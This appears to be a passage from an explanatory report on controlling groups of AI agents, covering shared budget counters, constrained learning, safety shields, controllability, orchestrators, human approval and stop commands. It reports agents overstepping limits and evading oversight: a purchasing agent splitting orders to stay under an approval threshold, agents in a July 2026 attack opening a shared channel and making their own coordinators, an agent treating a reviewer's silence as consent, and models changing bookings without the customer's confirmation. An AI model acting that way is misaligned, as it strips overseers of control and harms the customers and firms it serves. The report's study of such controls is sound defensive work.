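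| Split the budget equally | £100 | £500 |
| Send every purchase through one counter | £200 | £500 |

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that splits budgets between agents. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the library deducts the sub-agent's allowance from the agent's budget, so the two can't both spend the same money. A serious bug in an early version allowed negative allowances, so an agent with £500 could give a sub-agent −£100 and end up with £600.

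Splitting the budget needs no further communication, but it can leave one buyer short while others have money left over. If the hinge buyer needs £150 and the others need £40 each, the total is only £310, yet the hinge buyer runs out at £100.

A shared counter avoids this but has to handle simultaneous purchases. Say the group has £80 left and two agents each try to spend £60. If both read the counter before either pays, both see enough money and the group overspends by £40. The counter must check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. The first request then leaves £20, and the second fails. *Provable Authority* (2026) uses this method for purchases, reserving the amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential.

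The same method would protect the stock server that 200 agents overloaded. A counter could limit the whole group to 1,000 requests a minute. The method would also catch the purchasing agent that split its orders to stay below the approval threshold, if the firm set a limit on their total.

The drawback is that every purchase depends on the counter. If it fails, the firm must either stop buying or let agents buy unchecked. If a connection drops during a payment, the counter's software must check whether the payment went through before it releases the money or lets the agent try again.

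### Learning to keep costs down

Agents that learn from reward can also learn to respect a limit. The designer gives them a cost as well as a reward, such as one point for every collision between warehouse robots. Training then looks for the policies $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost for the whole team, and $d$ is the limit.

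A common way to do this is to put a penalty $\lambda$ on each unit of cost and train the agents to maximise $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$. The training program raises the penalty while the team's cost exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it while the cost is below it.

The word "expected" is the weak point. Suppose the robots can use a fast route or a slow one, and the designer allows one collision per shift on average:

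| Policy | Parcels per shift | Collisions per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 100 | 2 |
| Always slow | 80 | 0 |
| Fast on half the shifts, slow on the others | 90 on average | 1 on average |

Of these, the mixed policy delivers the most parcels while keeping the average number of collisions within the limit, so it is the correct solution. Yet on half of all shifts, the robots collide twice, which exceeds the limit.

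A limit $d$ on the average total cost restricts extreme cases somewhat. If costs can't be negative, the chance of a total cost of $k$ or more is at most $d/k$. With an average of one collision per shift, ten or more can happen on at most 10 percent of shifts. That might be acceptable if collisions only scratch boxes, but not if they injure people.

The designer can instead limit the probability of a bad shift, for instance to 1 percent, but some bad shifts will still occur. The average also applies only to conditions like those in training, so a new floor plan may change it. And because the robots learn to limit collisions by colliding, they should train in a simulator. Constrained learning therefore suits effects that a firm can tolerate in moderation, such as energy use or wheel wear.

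### Shields against unsafe combinations

A shield is a program that checks what all the agents are about to do and replaces any unsafe combination of actions before they carry it out. Suppose two robots approach a crossing from different aisles. Either can cross safely if the other waits, but they could collide if both go. The shield lets one go and makes the other wait.

The shield also has to consider what comes next, because a fast robot may be safe now but unable to brake in time. The designer's program therefore works out a set $W$ of safe states in advance:

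1. Start with every state in which no robots have collided.
2. Remove any state where no joint action is certain to lead to another state in the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

While the robots run, the shield allows a joint action only if every state that could follow is in $W$. If the robots start in $W$ and the program's model of the warehouse is correct, they can never leave $W$. This guarantee covers every run, whereas constrained learning controls only the average over runs. But if the floor is wet and braking takes longer than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer holds.

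The work grows very quickly with the number of robots. Two robots with five possible actions each have 25 joint actions. Ten robots have

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

While the robots run, the shield checks only one proposed combination at a time, but the program that builds $W$ may have to consider every combination in every state. The number of states also multiplies with each added robot. If each robot can be in 100 places, ten robots have up to $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ arrangements.

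Designers can reduce the work by giving smaller groups their own shields. For five pairs of robots, the shields have only $5 \times 25 = 125$ joint actions to check, but none would prevent a collision between robots from different pairs. A shield for each area of the warehouse would cover whichever robots are there, but it would need rules for robots that cross between areas, and those rules may make robots wait unnecessarily.

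Language-model agents add a difficulty beyond numbers, because an agent can send almost any text and nobody has a model of everything that might follow from it. Designers can still use the principle of checking an action before it takes effect, as the software that enforces permissions does for a limited set of tools.

### Steering a group through a few members

A person who can't direct every agent might still steer the group by controlling one and letting its influence spread. Control theory, a branch of engineering, has an exact test for when this works. In that field, a system is "controllable" if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other. This meaning is narrower than the sense of keeping agents within limits.

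Take three agents in a line, each with a number, such as its speed. At every step, each agent replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours'. Suppose a person sets agent 1, at one end, to any value $u$. The other two then change as follows:

$$x_2' = \tfrac{1}{3}(u + x_2 + x_3), \qquad x_3' = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + x_3).$$

Engineers write such rules as $x' = Ax + Bu$. Here $A$ describes how the two followers affect each other, and $B$ describes how the person's input reaches them:

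$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1/9 \\ 1/6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An input has effect $B$ after one step and $AB$ after two. With two followers, the system is controllable if the matrix $[B \;\; AB]$ has rank 2, meaning that neither column is a multiple of the other. That is true here, so the person can bring both followers to any pair of values.

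If both followers start at 0 and the targets are 6 for agent 2 and 3 for agent 3, the person sets agent 1 first to 18 and then to 12. After one step, agent 2 is at 6 and agent 3 is at 0. After two steps, agent 2 is still at 6 and agent 3 is at 3.

Now suppose the person controls agent 2, in the middle:

$$x_1' = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + u), \qquad x_3' = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_3 + u).$$

Both followers receive exactly the same influence. This time $B$ is $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $AB$ is $(1/4, 1/4)$, so one is a multiple of the other and the rank is only 1. Subtracting the two rules shows why:

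$$x_1' - x_3' = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_3).$$

The input cancels out, so the difference between the end agents' speeds halves at every step, whatever the person does. The middle agent has the most neighbours, but the person can't use it to choose different speeds for the end agents.

A positive result doesn't guarantee that the required settings are feasible or that the followers will stay where they are put. The person had to set agent 1 to 18 to bring the others to 6 and 3, which may be impossible for a real robot. The followers then don't hold those values, and agent 3 moves to 4.5 at the next step.

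The test works for robots or vehicles whose designers gave them such rules. Language-model agents don't meet its assumptions, because a message's effect depends on its wording and everything else in the context window, rather than being a fixed multiple of a number. The same message can also produce different responses. Doubling the pressure doesn't necessarily double the effect, either. In the naming games, committed minorities often had to reach a certain size to convert the group. Agents can also start new agents or open new channels, which changes $A$ while someone is trying to steer the group.

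### Orchestrators, approvers and stop commands

Most builders of language-model systems rely on more familiar means of control. Each has a point where work can pile up and a point where one fault can affect the whole group:

| Means | Where work piles up | What one fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Every task and result passes through one agent | A bad plan reaches all the workers |
| Human approval | Requests wait for a person | A tired or absent reviewer lets mistakes through or holds up the work |
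| Stop command | It has to reach every agent | Agents that miss it carry on |

An orchestrator can refuse a task, limit what each worker receives and check the results, but the workers depend on its plan. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. When authority shrinks with each delegation, the orchestrator also has the widest permissions in the group, so a fault there can do the most damage.

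An orchestrator also controls only the work that passes through it. In the July 2026 attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared channel and produced their own coordinators. So a builder who wants an orchestrator to enforce limits has to block other routes between the workers.

### How well does human approval work?

How well an approval requirement works depends heavily on whether software enforces it. Sikaroudi tested this with an airline's customer-service agent, whose instructions required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Simulated customers responded to the first request for confirmation by telling the agent to "just do it and stop asking", but would say yes if it asked again.

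Concordat hides the tools for changing a booking until the customer has said yes. When this rule was only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and the older GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. With Concordat enforcing it, neither model made any. Task success didn't differ significantly. Haiku completed 105 of the 128 runs with enforcement and 112 without, while GPT-4.1 completed 22 tasks with it and 20 without.

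The zero is unsurprising, because the software and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". That test would also accept "yes, but not that one", so Sikaroudi recommends a button instead. The prompt's frequent failures are more informative, and they were hard to see. In the first set of runs with Haiku, the standard agent broke the rule on 13 tasks but still got full marks on eight of them, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. When customers cooperated from the start, Haiku followed the rule without enforcement.

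This test had one agent and one person. In a group, the number of requests becomes the main problem. Suppose 200 agents each ask for approval three times an hour, and a reviewer needs two minutes per request. The agents make 600 requests an hour and one reviewer can handle 30, so the firm needs 20 reviewers. With only five, the queue grows by 450 requests every hour.

Reviewers under that pressure tend to approve requests without looking closely, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest sending reviewers only actions that are risky, unusual or hard to reverse. If 5 percent of the 600 requests qualify, one reviewer is enough. Someone then has to decide which requests are risky, and a wrong decision may let a serious one through unreviewed.

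A firm can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they catch. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the result with what reviewers catch when they have plenty of time.

A reviewer may also never answer. *FAOPs* (2026), which sets out rules for agent workflows, requires every wait to have a deadline and a defined response if the deadline passes, such as reporting failure. The safest response to silence is usually to refuse, but an agent in the July attack treated silence as consent.

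### Does "stop" reach every agent?

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop the agents it started. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the stop command to every agent below it. This fails if an agent in the middle has crashed, so as backups they recommend that agents shut down automatically after a set time and that the platform limit how many can run at once and how many resources they can use. They give no figures on how often a stop command reaches a whole group.

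Agents with more than one superior are harder to stop. In Zhou and Zhang's VERA system, a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains. If the planning agent and a sales agent both use the same delivery agent, withdrawing the planning agent's authority leaves the delivery agent running for sales. That is sensible in normal use, but a person who wants to stop the delivery agent has to revoke both chains of authorisation.

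Changes to a permission can also arrive too late. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers and lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Software should repeat the check at the moment of purchase. A cooling-off period would give the buyer another chance to cancel.

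People also need to know why an agent stopped. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes five outcomes: the work passed its check, the budget ran out, an approval is outstanding, someone used the kill switch, or an error occurred. Only the first gives any information about the quality of the work. Someone told only that a colleague's agent has "stopped" might use a half-finished result.

Finally, a stop command can't undo what has already happened. Hinges that have left the warehouse will still arrive, and another firm doesn't have to delete data it has received.

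### Who can act?

All these means assume that somebody can apply them. The study that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government in August 2026 distinguishes three situations by how much common governance the agents share:

| | One organisation governs all the agents | Several organisations agree on rules | Nobody governs all the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit total use | It runs a counter for the group | A shared platform sets quotas or prices | Each organisation limits its own agents |
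| Stop the group | It can stop every agent | Members stop their own agents, and the platform can pause activity | Nobody can |
| Test the group | It tests the whole system | Members test together if the rules require it | Each tests against simulated outsiders |
| Trace a failure | It combines its own logs | Members share signed records | It depends on others' cooperation |

A firm that runs every agent in its system can use everything described so far, but a firm may wrongly believe it runs them all. If it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the firm doesn't control.

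In a federation, such as a marketplace with binding terms, the shared platform has to set some of the limits. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery. In most rounds the models quickly used up the resource, although they could have sustained it. A firm that tells its agents to hold back will lose out to firms that don't, so the platform has to enforce quotas. It can also slow or pause all agents when total use passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the threshold secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below it.

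If the furniture maker and the hinge supplier trade through such a marketplace, its rules could define "urgent", require both agents to confirm the terms, and delay the sale long enough for a person to cancel it. If they deal directly over the open internet without an agreement, neither can impose these rules on the other.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations that share no common governance to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy, even if they seem cooperative at first. An organisation can give its own agent a narrow task and few tools, which makes it safer but less useful. Or it can let a more capable agent deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards. This would require systems for checking identities and reputations, which are still largely immature.

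The study is a guide to possible controls and doesn't prescribe any of them. The Australian government funded it, but publication doesn't commit the government to act on it.

### Official guidance elsewhere

In 2026, NIST in the United States asked for comments, while other governments published advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with partners in the Five Eyes alliance, whose other members are Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

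Reid and colleagues recommend both documents as guidance on single agents, which firms need before they connect several agents. They also cite Singapore's framework for measures that matter more for groups of agents. Firms should give each agent its own identity and permissions instead of lending it an employee's account. They should label data with its origin, so that investigators can trace a harmful instruction back through a chain of agents. Organisations that share a system should map which data crosses borders, so that each can check its legal duties.
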